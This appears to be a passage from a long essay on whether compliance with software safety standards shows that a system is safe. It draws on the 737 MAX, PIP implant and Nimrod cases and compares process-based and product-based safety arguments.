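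Nuclear Automation Engineering also says there is no evidence that following IEC 61508 produces significantly fewer design defects than following the standards the American nuclear industry already uses. Answering this objection would require comparing EPRI's figures with a similar record for equipment built to those other standards. The Nuclear Energy Institute drew on EPRI's hazard analysis tools in a later version of its guidance and asked the NRC to review that version.

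### The airline record

Passenger aviation provides the most encouraging evidence. When Daniels wrote in 2014, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. He found this comforting and surprising. Rushby concluded in 2011 that certification under DO-178B seemed to be effective.

The record depends on what counts as a software failure. Daniels cites an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances that nobody had foreseen. According to Daniels, most of the computer-related incidents in a compendium by Ladkin were of this kind. DO-178B aims to ensure that software correctly implements its requirements, so the record is good evidence that developers achieve that aim, but weaker evidence that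 the software is safe.

Pilots also prevent some failures from becoming accidents. On a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, a unit that supplies flight data failed and upset the aircraft in flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails. If so, the same rate of software failure could cause more accidents in future.

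The record has become less reassuring since 2014. Flight-control software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and in late 2025 a problem with a flight-control computer led to a recall of A320-family aircraft. Counts of lost aircraft exclude recalls, although a recall may provide as much evidence about the software as an accident would.

Even a perfect record would leave the cause uncertain. Rushby thought that DO-178B's requirements were sound and that developers applied them diligently, but that the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism might also explain the standard's success. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway make a similar objection to inferring from a good record that a standard works. The developers who comply may be careful ones who would build safe software without the standard. They add that nobody has measured the correlation between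 compliance and safety. Measuring it would be hard because standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others.

### What would settle the question

Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 on how to find out whether safety standards work. Participants first had to agree on what "work" means, since standards rarely include a testable claim about their own effects. A standard might reduce uncertainty about how software will behave, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent developers out of the industry, or give certifiers the power to block bad systems. An approving engineer used this power on the C program that Daniels analysed, keeping it off the aircraft. The standard can be useful in this way even if level A software does not fail measurably less often than level B.

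The best evidence would come from the companies that build and operate the systems, but they may keep their records private for fear that competitors will learn from them or that somebody will use them in a legal claim. Records from different companies may also be impossible to compare, for example if one company logs every defect and another logs only those found after the first round of tests. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the data, remove the companies' names and pass the results to researchers.

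Researchers can also study one measure at a time, for example by planting known defects in a program and counting how many of them reviewers find. Such an experiment can show cause and effect, which service records cannot. But the participants may be students, who are easier to recruit than professionals and may perform differently, and a small sample program may not resemble flight software. Measures may also work better in combination than separately, so researchers cannot simply add up the individual results to get a result for the standard.

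Few such experiments exist. Graydon and Holloway report that experts disagree about the value of MC/DC testing and that little public data on it exists. German's comparison of levels A and B would have been useful evidence if the code had already been through MC/DC testing. Graydon and Holloway also mention work on coding rules such as MISRA C, which restricts how programmers use the C language. But they say that definitive evidence is rarely available for any technique the standards require or recommend.

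Daniels thinks the ideal study would use service histories of software developed to DO-178B, but doubts that the data exist or that industry would release them. He instead proposes an experiment on existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify the software to level D. A second team would verify it to level C, then do the extra work for level B and finally for level A. The researchers would record the number of defects found and the effort spent at each stage.

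This would be a fairer comparison than the C-130J analysis, because both teams would examine the same code and the second team would complete the verification for each level before counting defects. It would also show what each increase in rigour adds. If the work for level A found no defects that the work for level B had missed, that would be evidence against the value of the extra objectives, at least for that program. But with only two teams, a difference between levels D and C might reflect the skill of the people. The experiment would also test only verification, not the effect of writing software to the standard from the start. Because it would count defects, researchers would need to estimate how often each one would cause a failure to infer failure rates.

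Daniels wants the answer because companies trying to cut costs argue that some of DO-178B's objectives are unnecessary. They may be partly right, but nobody knows which objectives keep aircraft safe, so removing one could lead to an accident.

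## What goes wrong when compliance is taken as proof of safety?

Regulators have to approve or reject systems without knowing which parts of a standard make a difference to safety. They often assume a system is safe if its developers followed the standard. But developers may follow the standard and still build something dangerous, because the standard did not require enough for that system. Their records may also show compliance when they did not comply.

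Rushby explains why nobody may notice that a standard demands too little. When the people who write a standard debate what evidence developers must produce, they are in effect constructing a general safety case for a whole class of systems, but they rarely write the argument down. An assessor can therefore check a developer's file against the list of required evidence, but has no stated argument for why that evidence would show this particular system to be safe. If the system has an unusual feature that needs more scrutiny, the developer can satisfy the standard without examining that feature more closely.

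The missing argument also causes problems when developers want to depart from the standard. American regulators accept DO-178B as one way to get software approved, but not the only way, so a developer may replace an objective with another method that serves the same intent. However, the standard does not state most of these intents. For example, a developer who replaced MC/DC testing with another thorough form of testing might not realise that MC/DC also exposes vague requirements and unreachable code.

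In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez accept that an argument from process cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. In one of their examples, a team uses model checking, an automated search for design faults, without training in formal methods. The records show that the team did the task, but the design may still contain faults. They propose a tool that searches a model of the development process for missing evidence, such as proof of a designer's skills, and then generates the argument. They demonstrate it on a European standard for space software. The tool can help to show that developers have planned everything the standard requires, but not that those requirements are sufficient for safety.

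### Faithful software and wrong requirements

Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements, which is a direct problem for inferring safety from compliance. Developers satisfy DO-178B by matching the written requirements, but people judge a failure by what the requirements should have been. In Rushby's example, the software requirements for a fuel management system describe how to pump fuel between tanks, but safety depends on keeping the aircraft balanced, avoiding structural overload and supplying the engines. Software could pump fuel exactly as specified and still unbalance the aircraft.

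Engineers derive the system requirements under one guideline (ARP 4754A) and the detailed software requirements under another (DO-178B). Developers must show that the two sets agree, but Rushby suspects that many of the faults arise in the transition between them. A higher software level gives limited protection, because most of the extra work checks the code more thoroughly against requirements that may be wrong.

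The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent case. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a new function in the flight control computer, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's larger engines had made it unstable in some situations, and MCAS could respond by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one of them.

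In October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the jump seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings but not the use of the cutout switches. The next day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while a different crew tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

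In both accidents, MCAS responded to a high reading much as its designers had intended, but the reading was false. American regulations, as Rushby describes them, do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition. A function that one faulty sensor could trigger would therefore comply only if the safety assessment rated false activation as less than catastrophic. That rating depended on whether pilots could be relied on to recognise the problem and cut the power in time. The committee found that Boeing's assumptions about pilot response times were faulty. The Lion Air captain had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,100 hours and the first officer for more than 4,200, so lack of experience does not explain that crash.

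A mistake in classifying a failure also affects the rest of the process, because the software level depends on the classification. If developers classify a failure as less severe than it is, they can meet every objective for the wrong level, and their compliance records will show no problem.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The House transportation committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The committee's report, written by its Democratic majority staff, also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so the aircraft may have been less compliant than Boeing and the FAA claimed. If so, the certification process failed to detect the breach, and the certificate was still a poor guide to safety.

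### Who checks compliance

An approval adds to the evidence of safety only if the person who gives it understands the design and is free to reject it. The US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that the aircraft's chief project engineer had approved MCAS, an automated flight-control function, without fully understanding it. The committee also described the FAA's oversight of MCAS as fragmented.

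The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees. Rushby, writing before the crashes, acknowledged that this can look like a conflict of interest. He also noted in its favor that company engineers may know the system better than outsiders and that delegation provides many more reviewers. Boeing had an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a company's own staff act for the FAA, and its lead administrator was a Boeing vice president.

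The committee found conflicts of interest in this arrangement and called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". It blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the report's other main factors. Each of these problems makes an approval weaker evidence of safety. A reviewer under pressure to meet a schedule is more likely to approve a bad design, and concealment can lead even an independent reviewer to approve a design that differs from the real one.

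Better oversight might have exposed the reliance on one sensor, but Rushby also suggests technical protection against wrong requirements. A simple monitor can check whether a system meets its safety requirements during operation and raise an alarm when it does not, so that other systems ignore that system's outputs. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which is often less serious. On the 737 MAX, a monitor could have compared the two sensors and disabled MCAS when they disagreed. However, someone would still have had to think of that requirement, and counting completed objectives does not show whether anyone did.

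### A certificate for the quality system

In 2010, French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer with a certified quality system, had been making breast implants from industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* sets out the certifier's duties and what it did.

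Under the directive then in force, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices could choose a route called full quality assurance. The manufacturer hired a notified body, a private organisation with official authority to assess devices, to audit its quality system and examine a dossier on the product's design. The notified body then had to inspect the manufacturer periodically to check that it was applying the approved system. If the quality system followed the relevant European standards, the notified body had to presume that it met the directive's requirements.

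TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using an approved silicone. The German appeal court found no fault, because it considered regular announced visits sufficient when there was no suspicion of improper production.

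The German Federal Court of Justice asked the European court what the directive required. The European judges ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But notified bodies did have to be alert, and to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, because they could not do their job if they were free to ignore such evidence. The judges also ruled that the involvement of notified bodies was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. The ruling therefore did not settle whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault.

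The certificate was limited as evidence because the duty to look more closely began only when there was evidence of a problem, and routine audits could leave out the places where that evidence was most likely to be. Warnings could still come from elsewhere, such as complaints from surgeons, but by then patients would already have the implants. A manufacturer that was substituting materials could keep its procedures in order and prepare for each announced visit. The audits could show that PIP had a suitable system on paper and that its dossier described an acceptable implant, but they provided little evidence about the silicone in the implants it sold.

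An EU recommendation, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, addresses part of this weakness by asking notified bodies to add unannounced audits to their regular ones to check day-to-day compliance. Auditors can visit the manufacturer, or a supplier of crucial components if that is likely to be more effective. Surprise visits make it harder to stage compliance, but auditors still need to examine the goods or purchase records to find out what a device contains.

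### The Nimrod safety case

Boeing and PIP both needed approval under detailed rules. One response is to require a safety case instead, in which the people responsible for a system must argue that it is safe. Britain's Ministry of Defence required safety cases, but this did not prevent the loss of a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Leaking fuel met a hot pipe and caught fire in a part of the fuselage without automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

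Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The inquiry was not a statutory public inquiry, and it used ministry premises and some ministry staff. Even so, Pennington writes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that its conclusions and its naming of the people at fault leave no doubt about its independence.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarises what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The ministry outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. It did not deal with the lack of fire suppression, although fuel pipes ran close to pipes at 400 degrees.

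The document itself showed that the work was unfinished. According to an extract from the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave says the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. A reader who checked the hazards, and not just that the document existed, could have seen that it did not support its conclusion.

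The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Yet the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Crews and engineers had become used to the leaks, which seemed acceptable because there had been no disaster.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Companies wrote them to satisfy a requirement, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar criticism to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

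These findings weaken the claim that safety cases prevent box-ticking. A team can produce a required argument just as mechanically as it produces required test records. Rushby adds that a team writing its own safety case may lack the collective support that the people who write and use a standard give one another.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted the armed services to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that the document should argue that the risks are controlled and show where more work is needed. In a passage of the review quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and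 the Haddon-Cave Review*, he judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. We cannot test that claim, but it is plausible because the hazard came from where the pipes were, and discovering it required no new science.

### What compliance is worth

Standards have a strong defence. According to Rushby, they record much of an industry's accumulated experience and set a minimum level of safety, so systems built to them are very likely to be adequately safe. Aviation investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and later standards incorporate the lessons, so a new company can learn from past accidents without repeating them. Standards work best when new systems resemble old ones, as airliners usually do. Rushby thinks a single standard may suit medical devices less well because they vary so much.

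Some of the failures above also involved broken rules. PIP used silicone that did not meet quality standards. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA investigated Xtra Aerospace, the Florida company that had rebuilt the faulty sensor, and withdrew its repair certificate. It found that for almost ten years the company had failed to complete and keep required records, and had not shown that it had adequate equipment or trained staff. These cases support enforcing rules rather than abandoning them. However, stricter control of repairs might have prevented the Lion Air crash, but it would not have removed the danger of letting one sensor trigger MCAS. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its sensor failed.

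Regulators often require compliance before they permit a system to be sold or operated. Compliance is not necessary for safety, since engineers built some sound railway interlockings before the relevant standards existed. Refusing permission to systems that do not comply can still be sensible, because a developer who cannot produce test records or explain a change to the code has given the regulator good reason to worry, even if the system happens to be safe.

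Passing an audit is usually weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a system is safe, and that 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones would pass a compliance audit. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is safe after it passes is

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

A pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 80% to 86%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. A failure changes the probability more because most safe systems pass, but many unsafe ones do too.

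The strength of a pass as evidence of safety depends mainly on the share of unsafe systems that pass. If auditors check only the paperwork and 90% of unsafe systems pass, a pass raises the assessor's confidence that a system is safe by less than one percentage point, to about 81%. Confidence would reach 99% only if no more than about 4% of unsafe systems passed, and a pass would prove safety only if none did. Auditing the same records more carefully cannot achieve this if the requirements are wrong or the records do not describe the product. The auditors would also have to question the requirements and examine the product.

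## What does an argument from the product look like, and is it better?

An argument from the product starts with the harm a particular system could cause and works down to evidence that the system will not cause it. Much of the theory comes from the University of York, where Habli and colleagues argued that compliance with a standard was not enough.

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive one they only make it more probable. Safety arguments are rarely deductive. Suppose a developer follows all the measures for SIL 3 and concludes that the software will fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. Following the measures makes that conclusion more likely, but it doesn't show that the software achieves that failure rate. Habli and colleagues describe this as a large inductive gap between premise and conclusion.

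### How the York argument fills the gap

Part of the gap arises because developers replace a claim about how often the system fails with one about what the assessor knows. Habli and colleagues accept this change, because developers can rarely measure the failure rate. But they want developers to admit making it, and to justify why their confidence is high enough for the target they were given. They use "assurance" to mean justifiable confidence.

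The rest of the gap is between good documents and a safe function. An audit can show that a test report is honest and complete, but the tests may never have exercised the function that could kill someone. Habli and colleagues close this part of the gap with a product-based software safety argument. Engineers list the hazards of the whole system, work out how the software could contribute to each one, and write a software safety requirement to prevent each contribution. They then argue that the requirements are valid, traceable through design and code, and satisfied by the finished software.

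Habli and colleagues use the example of an air-to-air missile whose software could cause a premature launch. The safety requirement has a target of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the designers meet part of it by using two different software components, each of which can prevent the launch. If the target is a probability per mission, and if the components fail independently, each could fail with a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Testers could support that figure with about 21,000 failure-free demands. However, the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that assuming independence is risky. Habli and colleagues say only that each component has an easier target than the pair, without giving a figure, and that the argument needs separate support for the claim that makes two components better than one.

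Below this point, the missile has no further design features that would lower the failure rate. The remaining evidence consists of black-box tests and an analysis of a state machine, a model of the program's modes and the events that move it between them. This evidence makes the assessor more confident without making the missile any safer. Habli and colleagues mark where the argument changes from relying on design features to relying on this evidence, so that a reader can ask whether the confidence is enough for the target at that point.

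They offer no formula for answering that question. They say judgements of assurance will always be subjective, and that the developer and the reader must agree that the argument is sufficient. The gap between confidence and a failure rate therefore remains, but it is smaller and easier to see.

### Weaver's categories of evidence

Someone still has to decide how much evidence each requirement needs. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly sort the evidence by its role. Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. For example, an analysis of the software's longest possible running time can show that it meets a deadline. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence can be trusted. Reinforcement evidence, such as the safety record of similar systems in service, lets a developer extend the direct evidence to a more demanding goal. Each lowest-level goal in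 the argument normally needs direct and backing evidence, and some also need reinforcement evidence.

Weaver and colleagues judge the evidence by its relevance, coverage and independence. Coverage is the share of the goal that the evidence addresses. If a component depends on four resources and an analysis deals with two, the coverage is 50%, and a second analysis, also with 50% coverage, may add nothing if it deals with the same two. Items of evidence are conceptually independent if they rest on different theories, as testing and static analysis do. They are only mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, for example by running tests on a desktop computer and then on the real hardware. Even conceptually different methods lose independence if both rely on the same faulty data.

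Weaver and colleagues would replace integrity levels with a rule based on the number of independent items of evidence. A goal whose violation could cause a hazard by itself needs at least two, and a goal that matters only in combination with other failures needs one. This is easier to explain than a table of measures for each SIL. But it allows only two grades of rigour, and the requirement for two items could be met either by a thorough proof and a large test campaign, or by a quick review and a few test runs. Weaver and colleagues recognise this weakness and say they are considering thoroughness as a further criterion.

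### A door interlock argued both ways

Suppose a machine tool stands in a guarded cell that people enter to change the workpiece. An interlock keeps the door locked, and its software must never release the door while the spindle is turning. A sensor sends one pulse for each turn, and the software treats the spindle as stopped when no pulse has arrived for two seconds. The target is SIL 2, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

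| | Process argument | Product argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The software is good enough for a SIL 2 function. | The software never releases the door while the spindle is turning. |
| Reasoning | The developers applied the SIL 2 measures, and software developed in this way is good enough for SIL 2. | The software could cause the hazard by sending a stray release command, sending one too early or acting on a wrong speed. The evidence rules out all three. |
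| Evidence | Plans, training records, review minutes, coverage figures and an audit report. | Static analysis of every path to the release command, a timing analysis, and tests on the real machine, including a cut sensor cable and a restart while the spindle is slowing down. |
| Left open | Whether the measures prevented this failure in this program. | Whether the list of causes is complete and the evidence is sound. |

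The two-second rule is faulty. At 20 turns a minute, the spindle's pulses are three seconds apart, so the software releases the door while the spindle is still turning. The developers could complete every item in the process column without noticing the fault, because the code does what its specification requires.

The product argument makes the fault easier to find, but does not guarantee that anyone will find it. It needs two steps:

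door released ⇒ no pulse for two seconds ⇒ spindle stopped

The static analysis can prove the first step for every possible input. The second step concerns the sensor and the machine, and it is false at any speed below 30 turns a minute. An engineer who writes down both steps may well ask what happens at low speed. If the engineer instead writes "spindle stopped" in the specification to mean "no pulse", the proof will be valid but the door will still be dangerous. Testing is independent of the proof only if the testers measure the spindle's movement with a separate instrument. Tests that rely on the interlock's own sensor will repeat the mistake.

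Suppose a routine for logging faults occasionally overwrites the stored time of the last pulse. An engineer listing the causes of an early release may not think of the logging routine. A coding standard that prevents such overwriting throughout the program would still protect the door. Process measures have this advantage because they apply to the whole program, including the parts that nobody has connected with a hazard.

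A real project under IEC 61508 would also analyse hazards and test the interlock, so its file could contain most of the evidence in the right-hand column but still lack the reasoning that connects this evidence to the door. Neither argument establishes the failure rate. Doing so at 95% confidence would require about three million failure-free hours of testing.

### Baby walkers and pacemakers

A US National Academies committee supported the case for product evidence in *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007). The committee recommended that certification require explicit claims about dependability, evidence for them, and enough expertise to argue rigorously that the evidence is sufficient. It found that few, if any, existing schemes combined all three.

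One of the committee's cases shows how an explicit claim could help prevent an accident. A US soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite positioning device, then changed its battery. When the device restarted, it reset the coordinates to its own position. The soldier pressed "Fire", and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. A test of whether the device reset itself as designed would have passed, but the committee says hazard analysis should have revealed the danger. Engineers could then have required the software to check that a target was a safe distance away before sending its coordinates.

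The committee's other evidence comes from computer security. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities, even though it had not yet been evaluated. Microsoft credited steps such as studying likely attacks and running static analysis tools during development. This is a good reason to doubt the certificate, but it gives little reason to doubt process in general, because the steps Microsoft credited were changes to its development process. The comparison also comes from Microsoft, through a committee member who took part.

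The National Research Council is more cautious about aviation. It reports that many people credit certification for the excellent safety record of avionics, but says the record does not show that every measure in DO-178B is necessary. The committee questions the value of MC/DC testing, citing the disputed C-130J analysis and a survey in which 59% of respondents said the testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said it never did. The survey is more useful than the analysis, but it records respondents' impressions.

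Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford of McMaster University make a stronger demand for product evidence in *On Software Certification* (2010). They compare a pacemaker with a baby walker, a wheeled frame that holds up a child who cannot yet walk. An American standard for baby walkers specifies tests on the product, such as measuring the force needed to tip the walker over when an obstacle stops it. Regulators do not audit how the manufacturer designed it. For pacemaker software, regulators rely on generic standards for the development process. The paper compares this to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. An assessor may be able to infer from a good process what to expect of a company's products on average, but any one of them could be an exception.

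According to the National Research Council, recalls and safety alerts caused by software affected more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators between 1990 and 2000. These figures do not show that product tests would have caught the faults, and a baby walker is easier to test than a pacemaker. If a walker stays upright under a certain push, it will also stay upright under a slightly gentler one, so a few tests cover a wide range of conditions. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that software lacks this continuity. They give this as one reason why engineers turned to assessing the process, along with the lack of agreement on what to measure in a software product.

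Even for baby walkers, the first tests missed the main danger. They measured stability on a flat surface, so they could not show whether a child would fall down unprotected stairs. The standard later gained tests with a moving walker. Canada banned baby walkers altogether, and Wassyng and colleagues argue that the product standard helped the authorities reach that decision, because the authorities could see that even well-made walkers were dangerous.

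The McMaster and York groups both want evidence about the product, but they disagree about who should choose it. The slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons* describe the standards of older engineering disciplines as focused on the product and highly prescriptive. These standards specify which properties to determine and sometimes the exact method of analysis. Under the York approach, the developer chooses the evidence and argues that it is sufficient. So a standard can prescribe product tests, and a developer who chooses the evidence can still write a safety case that consists mostly of claims about process.

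### The defence of standards

Rushby's point about collective scrutiny applies mainly to the York approach. The committee that wrote the first version of the aviation guideline included manufacturers, academics, aircraft customers and certifiers, and developers have since tried its successors on many projects. Only one team and a few reviewers may ever examine an argument written for one interlock, and they may all make the same wrong assumption, such as that a spindle without pulses has stopped. Scrutiny of a standard cannot find that fault either, because the committee never saw the machine, but it can prevent developers from leaving out a whole type of check.

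Michael Holloway of NASA reconstructed the unwritten argument behind DO-178C in *Explicate '78* (2015). In his reconstruction, the guideline relies on engineers having already dealt with safety in the system requirements given to the software team. The objectives then support the claim that the software implements those requirements correctly. If the requirements are right, correct software is safe. This answers the complaint that the objectives are an arbitrary list, but it also shows that the argument is vulnerable to faults in the requirements, such as the interlock's.

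Daniels's warning about removing measures whose effects nobody understands is a problem for Weaver and colleagues, who think MC/DC and integrity levels have limited value in a safety case. They object that MC/DC has no stated connection with hazards, and want engineers to ask whether they have analysed every component that could cause a particular failure. But a developer who keeps only the measures the argument explicitly needs could lose the side benefits of MC/DC that Rushby noticed.

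The York approach also gives developers more to do. A small company has to invent an argument instead of working through a standard's list, and the regulator needs staff who can find fallacies in the argument and evidence against it. The Nimrod safety case showed how badly this can fail. Habli and colleagues call for guidance with examples from successful safety cases, but warn that companies seldom publish such cases because they contain commercial secrets, and that developers may treat any published example as the approved answer.

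York's solution is to supply patterns, general arguments with blanks for the details of a system. Weaver and colleagues provide them for each type of software failure, such as an output that is missing, late or wrong. The developer completes the pattern by arguing that the failure cannot happen, that it is improbable enough, or that the system detects and handles it. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried a set of York patterns in two real projects and assessed, among other things, how well they revealed gaps in assurance. Patterns reduce the work of writing an argument, but they don't reduce the risk that developers will treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

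Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, consider going further and using a template as the standard for one kind of product. The US Food and Drug Administration already strongly recommends that manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, submit an assurance case. A shared template for these pumps could receive the collective scrutiny that Rushby values and still address the hazards of a particular device.

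Applying a standard also requires judgement. The National Research Council reports that different organisations reached very different results when they evaluated software under DO-178B. One evaluator might accept a completed checklist where another would record many deficiencies, and the guideline's text was not enough to determine who was right. Extra guidance and training later made evaluations more consistent.

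### What a direct comparison found

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared the two approaches on the software of an aircraft's wheel braking system. They described how to construct an assurance case for the software and how to gain assurance in it by following prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that a successful regime has a role for both approaches.

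This conclusion is notable because it comes from researchers who had done much to develop the product argument. But they compared two ways of justifying the software and did not measure failures in service. Their comparison can help a regulator see what each approach provides, but not which one leads to safer aircraft. Product arguments therefore have the same problem as standards, since their advocates have good reasons to expect them to work but little evidence that they do.

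The two sides are closer than their criticisms suggest. Habli and colleagues say that much of the evidence developers produce under DO-178B may be useful in a product argument if someone connects it to specific safety requirements. They also want the process to be more rigorous where the argument relies more heavily on the evidence that process produces. Weaver and colleagues designed their framework to work alongside existing standards. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises both people who think compliance is sufficient and people who write assurance cases but ignore the experience recorded in standards. He considers combining the two approaches sensible.

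Wassyng and colleagues want certifiers to disregard the quality of the process that developers actually followed, but even they would require a fixed set of documents from an idealised process. Their example is the shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario. The regulator received more than twenty large binders of correctness proofs and licensed the station, but ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. For the redesign, the company agreed the documents with the regulator in advance and built a new development process, which included mathematical verification, to produce them. Licensing then went much more smoothly. The regulator mainly judged the agreed documents, but also wanted to understand the process that had produced them.

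## Why should a test result or a proof be believed?

The Ontario regulator had good reason to ask how the company produced its correctness proofs. People write proofs with the help of tools, and each proof applies to one version of a program. The proofs would look the same if the tool had a fault or the engineers had analysed an old version of the code. Anyone who relies on a proof or a test result therefore also needs evidence to support it, and most of that evidence is about the process that produced it.

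### What has to be true of a clean report

Suppose an engineer runs a static analyser on the reactor's shutdown software and files the result, "no run-time errors found". Run-time errors are faults such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or producing a number too large for its storage space. The report is product evidence, but it should be believed only if several other things are true.

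| What has to be true | How it could be false | Backing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer analysed the code that will run in the plant. | The analyser read a folder that missed a late repair. | Configuration records that tie the report and the installed program to the same version |
| The analyser is sound, meaning that it never misses an error of the kinds it covers. | Its makers let it ignore some errors to reduce false alarms, or it has a fault of its own. | The analyser's specification and the results of tests on it |
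| The settings match the plant's computer. | The engineer set it for 32-bit integers, and the computer uses 16-bit ones. | A reviewed settings file, stored with the result |
| Someone competent judged the warnings. | The engineer dismissed a real error as a false alarm. | A written reason for each dismissal, and the engineer's experience with the analyser |

An analyser's settings can matter as much as the code it checks. The plant's computer uses 16-bit signed integers, which cannot exceed 32,767, so a counter that reaches 40,000 will overflow. An analyser set for 32-bit integers would report no overflow, which would be correct for 32-bit integers but wrong for the plant's computer.

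A sound analyser has to report every error it cannot rule out, so it usually raises many false alarms. A result of "none found" often means that a person has dismissed all the warnings. In Adelard's study of an industrial controller, analysts reduced 2,462 findings to eight, so most of the final result came from their judgement.

Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* uses configuration control to illustrate a doubt that undermines the reasoning for a conclusion without suggesting that the conclusion is false. If a developer keeps poor records of versions, the testers may have run the wrong program or compared its outputs with the wrong expected values. Nobody has found a fault in the software, but the tests no longer give much reason to trust it.

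A short calculation shows how weak backing limits strong evidence. Suppose that an assessor sees a 30% chance that the program contains a run-time error, and that a valid analysis would certainly find it. Let *q* be the chance that the analysis is invalid for one of the reasons in the table, and assume that an invalid analysis always produces a clean report. After a clean report, the chance that the program still contains an error is

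0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7).

If *q* is 10%, the remaining doubt is 4.1%, and if *q* is 1%, it is 0.4%. These figures are invented, but whenever *q* is small, the remaining doubt is almost proportional to it. Even if the mathematics inside the analyser is perfect, the assessor's confidence still depends on whether someone chose the right folder.

Each item of backing has to answer a particular doubt. Knowing that the person who dismissed the warnings had used this analyser on this kind of code is much more useful than knowing that all the staff attended a safety course. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* sums up the thinking behind integrity levels as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". Backing should instead be judged by how well it answers the doubt, and a single version number may do that better than a year of meetings.

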